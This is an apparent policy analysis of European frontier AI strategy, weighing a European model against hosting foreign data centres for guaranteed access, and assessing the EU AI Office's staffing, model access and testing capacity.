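On 15 July 2026, the AI Office published a report of the expert discussions. Its summary, the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), treats private investment as the main driver of frontier AI. The experts therefore wanted the EU to improve conditions for developers first, starting with computing and energy. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer rules on training data, and better ways to attract and keep researchers. One worry about training data was that regulators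 might treat a model itself as personal data. Some experts also recommended public support for a few risky research projects in which Europe could lead.

The experts warned that the next one to two years "could be decisive". This is plausible because catching up costs more as the leaders grow. But CFG's Bálint Pataki had already said in September 2024 that the EU might have its last chance to catch up, and the AI Office's summary gives no test for deciding when it is too late. Some of the people who gave such warnings also worked for companies that could benefit from faster permits and public money.

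They also called weaker models an "imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. In cybersecurity, for example, the report mentions an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in a well-protected operating system. A defender whose model missed such a flaw would be exposed to any attacker whose model found it. But this is as much an argument for buying access to frontier models as for building them, because a European model that trailed the leaders would also be an imperfect substitute.

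The report summarises outside experts' advice. The AI Office points out that it is not a Commission position, and the College of commissioners has not adopted it. The AI Office has promised to prioritise the recommendations and work with others to carry them out. An official can therefore cite the report as evidence of expert opinion, but not as a decision to fund a European frontier model.

The Commission is nevertheless preparing to fund one on a smaller scale. CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes a research topic in Horizon Europe's 2027 programme for developing and training a frontier model with "state-of-the-art performance". The model should handle several kinds of data, act as an agent and use computing power efficiently.

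### The case for building

The Fable episode showed that Europeans can lose a foreign model overnight. In July 2026, researchers told British MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access either, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A day later, a House of Commons committee warned that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies. The UK is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so most EU governments have little reason to expect better treatment.

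Security services have another reason to want a domestic model. A national cyber agency might, for example, want AI to search the control software of the country's power grid for flaws. With a foreign service, it would have to send sensitive code to a company subject to another government's laws. That company might also refuse the request, because the same work could help an attacker. The agency would avoid both problems if it held a model's weights and ran them on its own computers.

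The agency would not necessarily need a European model, though. Some foreign developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can take back a copy once the agency has downloaded it. The agency would still depend on the developer for future versions and would have to check the model for hidden weaknesses. The case for a European model is therefore strongest where published models are not good enough or the agency cannot trust them.

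The Forum's report adds that leading developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them. These models increasingly help to build the next generation. Customers may therefore always be buying older models than the developer has, and governments see only part of what the technology can do. A European laboratory at the frontier would reduce this problem, but one a year behind would reduce it much less.

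### The case against

The first difficulty is that the cost of catching up keeps rising. Developers rarely publish their training costs, but according to Agenda Digitale, the computing used for frontier training was still growing four- to fivefold a year in 2026. At that rate, a laboratory that opened two years late would need 16 to 25 times as much computing to reach the same relative position. Better chips would offset part of the extra cost, but CFG's budget of €30 to €35 billion was for competing in 2026, so it is probably too low for a laboratory that opens in 2028.

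American hyperscalers would spend CFG's three-year budget in a little over two weeks at the rate Juijn cited when he criticised the Commission's data-centre plan. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of the American computing will serve customers rather than train models. But those customers also bring in revenue, which a public laboratory would not have at the start.

Europe's private developers are too small to close the gap alone. The two leading American companies had combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion in spring 2026, while European frontier developers together earned about 1 per cent as much as their non-European competitors. This suggests that the European developers, including Mistral, together earned about $600 million a year. CFG's laboratory would spend roughly twenty times that each year. Revenue limits how much a developer can spend without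 help from investors or governments, although it does not measure the quality of a model, and the American companies were still making large losses.

Mistral has also found work that does not require beating the leading American AI companies. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with CERN, the physics laboratory, to build what the two describe as the largest foundation model in physics. Such a model could be very useful to scientists, but it would not replace a general-purpose model in a hospital or ministry.

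In January 2025, CFG argued that the richest company would not automatically win, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had come close to the leaders with relatively few resources. But CFG noted in its later advice on RAISE that DeepSeek had still needed billions in infrastructure.

Juijn helped write CFG's 2024 report, but his emphasis has since changed. In June 2026 he told Science|Business that Europe was so far behind in large language models that it should assume "by default, we have lost that competition". He would put more money into data centres, energy, chips and robotics, which could give Europe bargaining power. He objects to betting everything on ambitious research projects but still supports some, such as work on "world models", which learn how the physical environment behaves and might help robots.

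Some people who worry about AI safety oppose a new laboratory for a different reason. If the main problem is that nobody can enforce limits on dangerous AI, another developer would not solve it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In the discussion of the essay, one contributor predicted that a European laboratory would remain two or three generations behind unless the leading developers paused. CFG would reply that the laboratory could improve the science of safety, but much of that research does not require Europe to train the world's most capable model.

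The evidence favours a smaller programme than the one CFG proposed. Europe could maintain a reasonably capable backup model for when foreign services are unavailable, and also fund several unproven approaches. Neither requires matching American spending. The backup would keep a ministry running during an interruption, but it would offer less protection against attackers with better models.

### What would change each side's mind

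The Horizon Europe project could be a useful test if it publishes its computing budget and lets outsiders evaluate the model. If its developers used a tenth of the leaders' computing and came within six months of them on tasks the model had not seen in training, Juijn's assumption that Europe has lost would be hard to defend. If they had ample computing and still finished more than a year behind, supporters of a European rival would need to explain why a larger laboratory would do better.

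Supporters of building should also reconsider if an access agreement kept European services running through an actual American restriction. Opponents should reconsider if a restriction on allies lasted for months and neither older nor published models could do essential work. A breakthrough in world models would complicate both positions, because Europe might then be able to lead in an important kind of AI without first catching up in language models.

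## Should Europe host foreign data centres in return for access to frontier AI?

If Europe is unlikely to build a leading AI model soon, it could try to secure reliable access to foreign ones. Europe 2031 (Juijn et al., June 2026) proposed giving American companies land, electricity and fast permits for data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed European access to frontier AI. Three months later, a group that included well-known economists and former politicians published a related plan with a numerical target and a price. The trade makes sense if access to the best models becomes vital and the US government would honour the deal, but both conditions are uncertain.

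### A story about decline

*Europe 2031* (2026) is a story of about 18,000 words told through two fictional characters, one of them a Commission official who struggles to make her bosses take AI seriously. Five of its eight authors come from the circle of organisations around Arq, KIRA, the Oxford initiative and the Delta Institute. The others are Bakker, the investor Judith Dada and the journalist Tom Chivers, who turned a dry draft into a readable story. The format comes from *AI 2027*, an American scenario by the AI Futures Project. Arq covered some of the costs. *Europe 2031* says it is "not meant to be a prediction", but is plausible enough to take very seriously.

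The plot starts from scarcity. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States about 80 per cent, a comparison that Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* repeated at the launch (Chivers writes for Semafor's newsletter). Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) then describes how this weakness leads to a loss of influence:

- **2027:** An open-source model as capable as Claude Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China ban open frontier models, which makes Europe more dependent on closed American ones.
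- **2028:** Washington forces the Dutch government to stop ASML selling older chipmaking machines to China. Other member states offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return.
- **2029:** Compute runs short. The United States reserves most of its capacity for itself and a few allies, and most of Europe loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. EU governments vote on trade retaliation but fall short of a qualified majority.
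- **2030:** European companies lose ground to better-equipped rivals. The leading American AI company buys struggling carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. Unemployment and French public debt rise.
- **2031:** Washington demands control of ASML. Europe must choose between American protection, dependence on China and isolation.

The rationing in 2029 matters most because the later losses largely depend on it. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 makes an American restriction easier to imagine, but that order concerned security rather than scarcity and lasted 18 days. No government is yet known to have rationed AI between allies.

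The paper makes five recommendations. The first is to build tens of gigawatts of compute in Europe, in special zones with fast permits, partly through deals with American hyperscalers. The others are to form a coalition of middle powers, adopt Danish-style labour reform, support robotics and industrial AI, and write a positive vision of what AI could do for society, which the paper says it has not attempted.

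Juijn told Science|Business that he would ideally like European companies to own the data centres and sustainable power to run them, but he no longer thinks this is feasible. In his view, deals with hyperscalers would fill the gap while Europe builds its own cloud sector.

### The strategy that followed

Work on *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) began in May, before the scenario came out, and ended in September. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's Council of Economic Experts, convened the group, and Daniel Privitera of KIRA had the final say on disputes about content. Seven research leads did most of the drafting. A senior council reviewed the drafts. Its members included Aghion, Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

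A few people from industry commented on drafts, but their comments were not binding and they had no vote or veto. The project took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions, which does not rule out philanthropic funding. The document does not represent a consensus, so the people listed do not necessarily agree with all of it. This caveat matters for Daron Acemoglu, a council member whose low estimate of AI's effect on growth fits poorly with the idea of a new industrial revolution.

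The two projects overlap considerably. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* lists Fox as a research lead, Bakker as a council member and someone from Arq as a special adviser. Another research lead, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, had heavily shaped the plot of Europe 2031. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), a notice for a workshop with Fox, presented the strategy as the answer to the scenario. The strategy therefore does not independently confirm Europe 2031, although people like Schnitzer and Vestager had reputations to protect and good reason to check the details.

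The strategy has three pillars: access to frontier AI, economic strength, and safety. It considers both foreign and European models, but concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign ones because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It also advises governments to include AI threats in their crisis plans. It deliberately omits how companies adopt AI, who shares in the gains, and how AI affects the environment, though it calls all of these urgent.

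The main target is to raise Europe's share of world AI compute from 5 to 15 per cent by 2030. According to Tech.eu, this would take a European commitment of €100 billion, plus €1.5 trillion from private investors. Krone's *Experten-Papier* quoted a lower figure from Schnitzer, about €1.3 trillion. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reported that the special envoy Jim Snabe repeated the 15 per cent goal in an advisory report to the Commission.

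### What 15 per cent would take

Tripling Europe's share of the world's AI compute is much harder than tripling its capacity when the total is growing. If the total grew fourfold by 2030, Europe would need four times its present capacity to stay at 5 per cent and twelve times to reach 15 per cent.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which underlies the scenario, assumes even faster growth. It measures compute by the electricity it can draw and projects 2.3 gigawatts (GW) for Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom, at the end of 2026. If that is 5 per cent of the world total, the world has about 46 GW. For 2030, the forecast uses the AI Futures Project's world total of 300 GW, which it extends to 373 GW in 2031. Going from 46 to 300 GW in four years means growth of about 60 per cent a year.

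| World growth from end-2026 | World total | Europe at 15% | Multiple of Europe's 2.3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 184 GW | 28 GW | 12 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 300 GW | 45 GW | about 20 |
| Forecast for 2031 | 373 GW | 56 GW | about 24 |

Europe would have to more than double its capacity every year to reach 45 GW by the end of 2030. Schnitzer gives almost the same figure, an *additional* 45 GW by 2030.

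The Commission's goal of tripling data-centre capacity is far less ambitious. If Europe tripled its AI compute to 6.9 GW by 2030, its share of the forecast world total would fall to 2.3 per cent. RAND therefore advised the Commission to set targets as a percentage of global AI compute. Such targets would also adjust if the forecast were wrong. If world compute grew by 25 per cent a year, for example, 15 per cent would be only about 17 GW in 2030.

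Companies have already announced roughly that much. Europe 2031 counts 17.5 GW of existing and planned AI data centres in Europe by 2031, with the largest shares in France, Norway and Germany. This is less than a third of the 56 GW that a 15 per cent share would require that year. In the forecast, Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028 and then falls below 5 per cent in 2031.

Some of that fall may be an artefact of the method. The world total is projected from the supply chain, while the European figure comes from a list of announced projects, and companies have not yet announced everything they will build by 2031. But the forecast also assumes that most announced projects will go ahead, which may be too optimistic.

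### Money, power and permits

Private investment of €1.5 trillion over four years is €375 billion a year, or about $437 billion. The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) put the AI investment of the five biggest American spenders at $450 billion in 2026. Europe would need to attract nearly that much every year until 2030. Von der Leyen hopes that integrating Europe's financial markets could bring in €470 billion of extra investment, but even if all of it went into data centres, it would cover less than a third of the €1.5 trillion.

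The EU is struggling to find even much smaller amounts for its gigafactory programme. In July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven sites, with a headline value of €30 billion. In *Bloomberg*, a summary of the news agency's reporting, Reporter.gr says €10 billion would be public money but only €2 billion was available. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the committed amount at about €1 billion.

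Eighteen of the 27 governments pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government told the Commission it had no room in its budget. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) named Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as the backers of the largest planned sites.

Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kW, seven sites would draw about 1 GW in total. The Future Society's *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* warns that by 2030 the largest foreign data centres could have 200 times the compute of a single gigafactory.

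Electricity is a more serious constraint. Πίπης, in *Ευρώπη*, cites a Commission estimate that all the EU's data centres, including those that do no AI work, will grow from about 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030. The strategy's target of 45 GW for AI alone is well above that, even allowing for sites in Norway and the United Kingdom. Running continuously, 45 GW would use about 394 terawatt-hours a year. Actual consumption would be lower because data centres don't always run at full power, but the grid would still have to meet peak demand.

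The scenario would put the new sites where low-carbon power is plentiful: near hydropower in the Nordic countries, nuclear plants in France and solar farms in Spain and Portugal. It would also use old industrial sites in Germany and Poland, some of which already have grid connections of a gigawatt or more. Reusing those connections is probably the quickest option, but nobody has shown that there are enough of them for 45 GW.

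Time is also short. In a Financial Times article summarised in Insider.gr's *Ντράγκι*, Mario Draghi wrote that a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, because permits and grid connections take longer there. A German project that started in January 2027 would open in July 2030, leaving almost no room for delay before the deadline. CFG's *Special Compute Zones submission* says that permits in the EU often take more than 48 months, which would push the opening past the deadline. RAND suggests special zones where a single authority within EuroHPC would have to decide on permits within a fixed time.

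Draghi also asks who would use the new capacity. He estimates Europe's unmet demand at about 3 GW now and 14 GW by 2030, less than a third of the extra capacity Schnitzer wants. European companies often buy computing on one-year contracts, which are too short to finance a data centre. Draghi therefore proposes that they form consortia and sign longer contracts. ASML, Capgemini and Amadeus have joined a group doing this with Mistral, to support 1 GW by 2030. Meeting the 15 per cent target would require either European demand to grow much faster than Draghi expects or foreign customers to use the rest.

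### What would an access agreement say?

Europe 2031 calls for terms that keep the data centres under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. Its recommendation does not specify who would sign the deal or what would happen if someone broke it.

Suppose an American hyperscaler wanted to build a 2 GW site in Portugal to run its own models and those of a partner. In return for a fast permit and a grid connection, the Portuguese government might ask for four promises:

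- to release new models in Europe on the same day as in the United States
- to reserve a fixed part of the site's capacity for European customers, including during a shortage
- to keep existing models running for a year after any withdrawal
- to let European authorities test each model before its release

The second promise matters because a data centre in Portugal can serve customers in Texas, so having the machines in Europe does not by itself give Europeans any computing time. If the permit required priority for European customers, a Portuguese regulator could at least inspect the site and impose penalties.

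Portugal could enforce these promises against the company, but the company could not keep them if Washington issued another order like the one in June 2026. The agreement would therefore also need a promise from Washington not to restrict the models without notice and consultation. No European court could enforce that promise, so if Washington broke it, Europe's remedy would be to retaliate. Retaliation requires the kind of majority that EU governments fail to reach in the story.

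Frederike Kaltheuner, a technology policy researcher, makes this objection in a long essay on the scenario. She points out that the American rationing of 2029 is a routine response to a shortage, and argues that a guarantee is worthless if it holds only when Washington gives up nothing to keep it. The authors could reply that rationing happens in the version where Europe failed to build, so it does not show that a Europe with 15 per cent of world compute would be rationed too. That is fair, but Washington would still be most tempted to break its promise during a shortage, when Europe would need it most.

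Data centres in Europe would give European governments some power over their American owners. RAND recommends building AI-critical infrastructure so that the EU can negotiate continued access to compute and frontier models. At the strategy's price of around €30 billion or more per gigawatt, 10 GW of data centres would cost around €300 billion or more. Most of this property would be American-owned, and European governments could tax it, regulate it or, in an extreme case, seize it. Companies with that much invested in Europe would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against cutting off European access.

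Seizing a data centre would not give Europe the models, though. The owner could delete or lock the model weights from abroad, leaving Europe with the chips but only the models it already had. The chips would also lose much of their value within a few years, so Europe would have to keep attracting new American investment to maintain its leverage.

A US government that valued the deal might also ask for more than permits. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), predicts that Washington will sell AI infrastructure through individual negotiations and make access conditional on regulatory concessions. A European government might be tempted to negotiate alone and offer looser enforcement of EU rules. Guaranteed access in return for not applying the AI Act would be a poor bargain for people who want access so that Europe can reduce the risks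 of AI.

The Commission is working on less ambitious protection that would not require 45 GW of data centres. The Record reported that it plans criteria for who should get access to restricted models and contingency measures in case access is withdrawn, and that it may buy access jointly for several public bodies. Joint purchasing could win better contract terms, and a tested fallback would help regardless of why access was cut off.

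### Who would join the coalition, and is ASML real leverage?

The strategy proposes that willing member states work together to secure the AI supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that this alliance would exploit the chokepoints Europe controls, above all ASML's lithography machines. The scenario instead proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea. This coalition could demand access to frontier AI, push for safer models, and perhaps mediate between Washington and Beijing.

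A small group can decide faster than 27 governments, and its members control different parts of the supply chain. Kaltheuner objects that the members would also compete for the same chips, money and energy. For example, companies have announced data centres of about 4 GW in South Korea and 3.6 GW in Canada.

Under the compute forecast's assumptions, most of Europe's extra share would come from the United States (9 percentage points) and China (1.5 points), which partly addresses this objection. But the plan requires the cooperation of the United States, which would give up more than any other country.

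Supporters of using ASML as leverage argue that every frontier developer depends indirectly on its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company makes. Sceptics doubt that Europe could use this leverage, because ASML relies on American technology and the US government could retaliate.

CFG's *The Geopolitics of AGI* accepts that ASML gives the EU leverage in theory, but says that geopolitical sensitivities and partners' worries about spreading powerful AI more widely limit that leverage in practice. In the paper's scenario, the Netherlands gives in to Washington in 2028, and by 2031 ASML has become the reason for an American ultimatum.

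A halt in sales would also work slowly. The scenario's forecast assumes about 700 EUV machines in use by 2031. Machines already in factories would keep printing chips, so stopping new deliveries would slow the growth of chip supply long before it reduced supply. Refusing maintenance and spare parts would have a faster effect, but it would first hurt chipmakers in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, which Europe would want as partners. It would also delay the chips for Europe's own new data centres, so the more of them Europe builds, the more it would harm itself by stopping ASML's exports.

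ASML therefore looks more useful for blocking an extreme American demand than for winning access to each new model. It may be more valuable in a deal that benefits both sides, such as better export terms for ASML in return for guaranteed chip deliveries. The European Commission reported that experts at the AI Office's forum asked for a clear assessment of Europe's current and potential leverage. That assessment should come before anyone relies on ASML as a threat.

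Some critics think the scenario underrates Europe's position because it treats AI as a race with a single finishing line. If several countries and companies end up with powerful AI, they argue, the EU's large market and its working relations with both Washington and Beijing are very valuable, since AI companies with enormous costs need customers. This argument is weaker when compute is scarce because, as Juijn has pointed out, suppliers in a severe shortage could sell everything elsewhere.

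### What if the forecast is wrong?

Kaltheuner's main complaint is that the scenario vividly describes the harm of ignoring a true forecast but never mentions the harm of acting on a false one. Europe could spend billions, weaken democratic safeguards and become more dependent on three American cloud companies to prepare for a future that never arrives. She agrees that European policy has been too slow. But she says that in the closed meetings she has attended since June, people have moved from asking how Europe can achieve sovereignty to assuming it needs proprietary frontier models, whatever it takes. This is only one participant's impression, but it explains why she took a work of fiction so seriously.

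Kaltheuner thinks the plan makes sense only if several assumptions all hold. One is that AI will spread through the economy in years rather than decades, although Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that even transformative technologies spread slowly. Another is that the best models will keep a substantial lead. Citing Epoch AI, she notes that this lead shrank from one or two years in 2023–24 to an average of three or four months in 2026. If a hospital can use a free model that matches the best one from a few months earlier, losing access to the newest is only an inconvenience.

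The deal must also make economic sense for Europe, which gains only what is left after American companies have charged for their models and infrastructure. If models become interchangeable, prices will fall and there will be little need to pay for guaranteed access. If companies build their models so deeply into customers' work that switching becomes too expensive, Europe will have agreed to a deal that locks it in. Kaltheuner compares the proposed data centres to a factory that makes someone else's cars and loses value quickly, unlike a road, which any traffic can use.

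She also doubts that Europe could lead in robotics while relying on hyperscalers. Amazon alone has more than a million industrial robots, and its cloud division gives credits to robotics start-ups. She warns that AI investment could collapse, which would hurt European savers, while the largest American companies would probably survive.

In the scenario, both Washington and Beijing ban open models, which removes one of the best alternatives. Kaltheuner finds this implausible for China, which uses open models to spread its technology, and adds that nobody can recall weights already published. She would have public bodies buy services that run on open models, which would give European cloud companies the steady demand they need to invest. She would also require AI products to work with one another so that customers can switch.

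The authors would probably answer that a capability gap can be decisive in some areas. In their ransomware episode, the organisations locked out of their systems are those that had switched to European providers and whose defences were well behind the frontier. That does not show that a lag of three or four months would be as harmful. The authors could also argue that the lead may widen again if AI speeds up AI research, which would make the recent trend a poor guide. Kaltheuner rightly calls this a bet that the trend will break, but assuming that the gap will stay small is also a bet.

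The cyber example also weakens the case for a huge building programme. A national cyber agency needs the best model, but only a tiny fraction of a gigawatt to run it. The 45 GW are for ordinary use across the economy, where slightly older models are most likely to be good enough. Europe could negotiate access for defenders separately and much more cheaply.

Suppose Europe spent €100 billion of public money on the plan, and that this would prevent €500 billion of losses if frontier access became vital and the American guarantee held, but would otherwise be wasted. The spending would pay off only if the chance of both was above 20 per cent. If there were an even chance of access becoming vital, the guarantee would then need a more than 40 per cent chance of holding. These figures are invented, but any defence of the plan has to estimate both probabilities. The scenario includes a long argument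 that access will become vital, but very little on whether the guarantee would hold.

Other critics of the plan share its proponents' fear of AI catastrophe. They think the plan makes sense only under oddly narrow conditions: AI must be powerful enough to ruin economies that lack it, but not so powerful that competition between countries stops mattering. They also worry that a race to build would distract governments from slowing AI down together, and they see the real conflict as one between a few dominant companies and everyone else. According to the forecast, the location of data centres will not affect the world's total compute, because chip factories already produce as much as they can. If so, hosting would not speed up AI much, but it would do nothing to slow it down either.

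### Energy, labour and deregulation

In the scenario's compute forecast, a 15 per cent share in 2031 is about 55 GW. Kaltheuner calculates that this would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024. She argues that it would set back Europe's climate goals unless developers added as much renewable power and storage as they used. Juijn admits that he no longer expects all the data centres to run on sustainable power, which supports her concern. People living near planned sites, such as Google's in Kronstorf, Austria, are also raising questions about electricity, water and local benefits.

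The Commission has started to set conditions. In June 2026 the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said that companies must support clean power and recycle waste heat (Stan, *EU tells Big Tech*, 2026). From August 2027 large data centres must display a label rating their energy and water use from A to G. The Commission also plans binding minimum standards for new and renovated sites, according to DCNews' *UE pune presiune pe giganții tehnologici să se alinieze politicilor ecologiste*. But only 36 per cent of sites report the data already required of them, so enforcement will have to improve before the ratings are of much use.

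The standards would conflict with the offers Europe might have to make. Its electricity is expensive and its permits are slow, so Kaltheuner expects hyperscalers to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power, as they do in American states. Governments can speed up permits without weakening standards, because an authority with enough staff can apply the same rules in six months. But waiving water limits or giving a data centre priority over nearby factories would be a real sacrifice. The proposals would be easier to judge if their supporters said which rules they would never relax.

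Kaltheuner sees the labour proposals as a transfer from the public to companies, since workers would lose protection while the owners of AI kept the profits. The Danish model is more balanced than that, because it also supports workers who lose their jobs, and the authors call for the gains to be distributed fairly. But they propose no tax to pay for the support. If AI reduced revenue from taxes on wages, a government could become unable to afford the support just after making dismissal easier. Passing the funding and the benefits before changing the dismissal rules would reduce that risk.

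Her political objection is harder to answer with better drafting. She thinks the language of emergency encourages governments to bypass normal democratic procedures and reduces public scepticism to a communications problem. The scenario acknowledges that many voters dislike AI and proposes a more positive story in response. Voters in a town with a new data centre may reasonably want a say in the terms, such as who gets electricity during a shortage and what happens to the site if the company leaves.

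The evidence supports hosting some foreign data centres, on terms that would be worthwhile even if Washington broke its promise of access. Governments could prepare sites and grid connections first, since these would remain useful to European companies or other industries, and leave investors to buy the chips as demand appears. Permits could reserve capacity for European customers and require operators to pay for their grid connections and new clean power. Public bodies could keep an open model ready as a fallback. If American companies refused these terms, Europe would have learned at little expense how much they value its sites and market.

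## Could European institutions detect and handle AGI-level risks?

If more European hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on foreign frontier models, governments will need to notice when one of those models becomes dangerous. In December 2025 Negele and colleagues found that European institutions had only limited awareness of progress at the AI frontier. To handle the risks, a public body needs people who understand the models, access to the models, the ability to test them, authority over the companies, and a procedure for emergencies. The EU has strong legal authority but is much weaker in the other four areas.

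### People

The AI Office took about two years to reach the staffing level the Commission had announced for its launch. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would start work with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). By early 2025 it had about 85, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, as the German MEP Axel Voss complained at the time.

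Counts from 2026 differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission's page lists more than 125, and press reports put the safety unit at 35 to 40. By any of these counts, a few dozen people oversee the most capable models of every American, Chinese and European developer that sells in the EU.

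The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, published when the Office was little more than 100 days old, the think tank CFG had complained about this vacancy and the empty post of lead scientific adviser. The adviser's post eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, whom the Commission introduced as enforcement began, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

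The Office has attracted some good specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted 27 technology specialists from two early rounds of hiring, and the safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. But recruitment is slow, which Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes largely to rigid pay. EU staff rules set salaries by grade, so the Office cannot simply match an offer from an AI company. Pay is probably not the whole explanation, because career officials normally want to run a Commission unit, yet the top job in the safety unit stayed open for about eighteen months.

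The EU AI Office's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, a figure that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites with approval. The Office could have about 70 per cent of that number by the end of 2027 if the recommendation covers both units, but it would still be far short if the recommendation covers only the safety unit.

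The usual comparison is with the UK AI Security Institute. Voss counted more than 150 people there in early 2025, five times as many as the EU had working on its AI law. If the institute has not grown since, it is still nearly four times the size of the EU's safety unit. The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, more than the AI Office's whole starting budget. It also hired faster. CFG noted that the institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier laboratories in less than three months.

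This comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office because the two bodies do different jobs. The British institute studies models and tests them with the developers' consent, but it has no law to enforce. The AI Office needs lawyers and investigators as well as scientists, and it can demand access that the institute has to request. Still, its investigators will have trouble using those powers if they cannot judge a developer's technical answers.

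A scientific panel fills part of the gap. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) describes it as a group of 60 independent experts, appointed for two years, who advise on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. But its members have other jobs, so it cannot replace a team that can spend three weeks testing one model.

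### Access to models

The AI Office needs access to frontier models to check whether developers comply with the law, and it has a legal right to that access. ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and the national cyber agencies want access to the best models so they can find flaws in European systems before attackers do. The AI Act gives them no right to access for this purpose, so they depend on the developer's permission and on the US government.

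The EU had to wait months before it could test Claude Mythos. An EU official admitted that the same could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Such a delay matters a lot in cybersecurity. If a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, somebody else may find them first while the EU waits for access.

Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. These teams could see models that a company uses internally but has not yet released, which include the most capable systems. But inspectors who spend years in a company's offices may come to see things the company's way. Banking supervisors face a similar problem, and rotating staff between companies would reduce it. However, the safety unit has about 40 people, so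 three teams of five would take more than a third of them.

### The ability to test them

The Commission's main response to the gaps in access and testing is its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published in July 2026. The table shows the parts most relevant to frontier models, as The Brussels Times and the Greek site Infocom describe them.

| Measure | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| European capacity to evaluate advanced models for cyber risks | Commission, through a call for proposals | 2027 |
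| Blueprint for access to advanced AI for cyber defence | Commission and ENISA | End of 2026 |
| Secure platform for testing AI, with simulated networks | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service | End of 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-assisted attacks | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Competition for AI tools that repair software flaws | Commission | End of 2026 |

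The evaluation capacity would support independent tests before a model goes on sale, which would help the AI Office with enforcement. The blueprint would set criteria for who may use restricted models: EU bodies, national authorities, security companies, researchers, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. On the test platform, experts could let a model attack a copy of a hospital network without endangering a real one. The EU puts the plan's funding at €200 million, drawn from two existing programmes, until the current budget ends in 2027.

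There is little sign so far of finished work. The AI Office updated the AI Act's Advisory Forum on the plan on 16 November 2026, but Uuk mentions no completed measure in an account of the meeting. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In 2025 it also offered outside organisations contracts worth about €9 million to work on tests for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These contracts are useful, but they were offered before models like Mythos existed, and few independent organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

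Until the new capacity is ready, the AI Office has to rely mostly on what developers tell it. For example, a developer might report that its model failed to break into a simulated hospital network. That result is more reassuring if testers gave the model 2,000 attempts rather than 20, because a patient attacker can keep trying. Martino Lena argues that decisions like these, including what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive, and when to stop testing, shape the result, yet providers don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let the AI Office compare them across providers while leaving providers free to choose.

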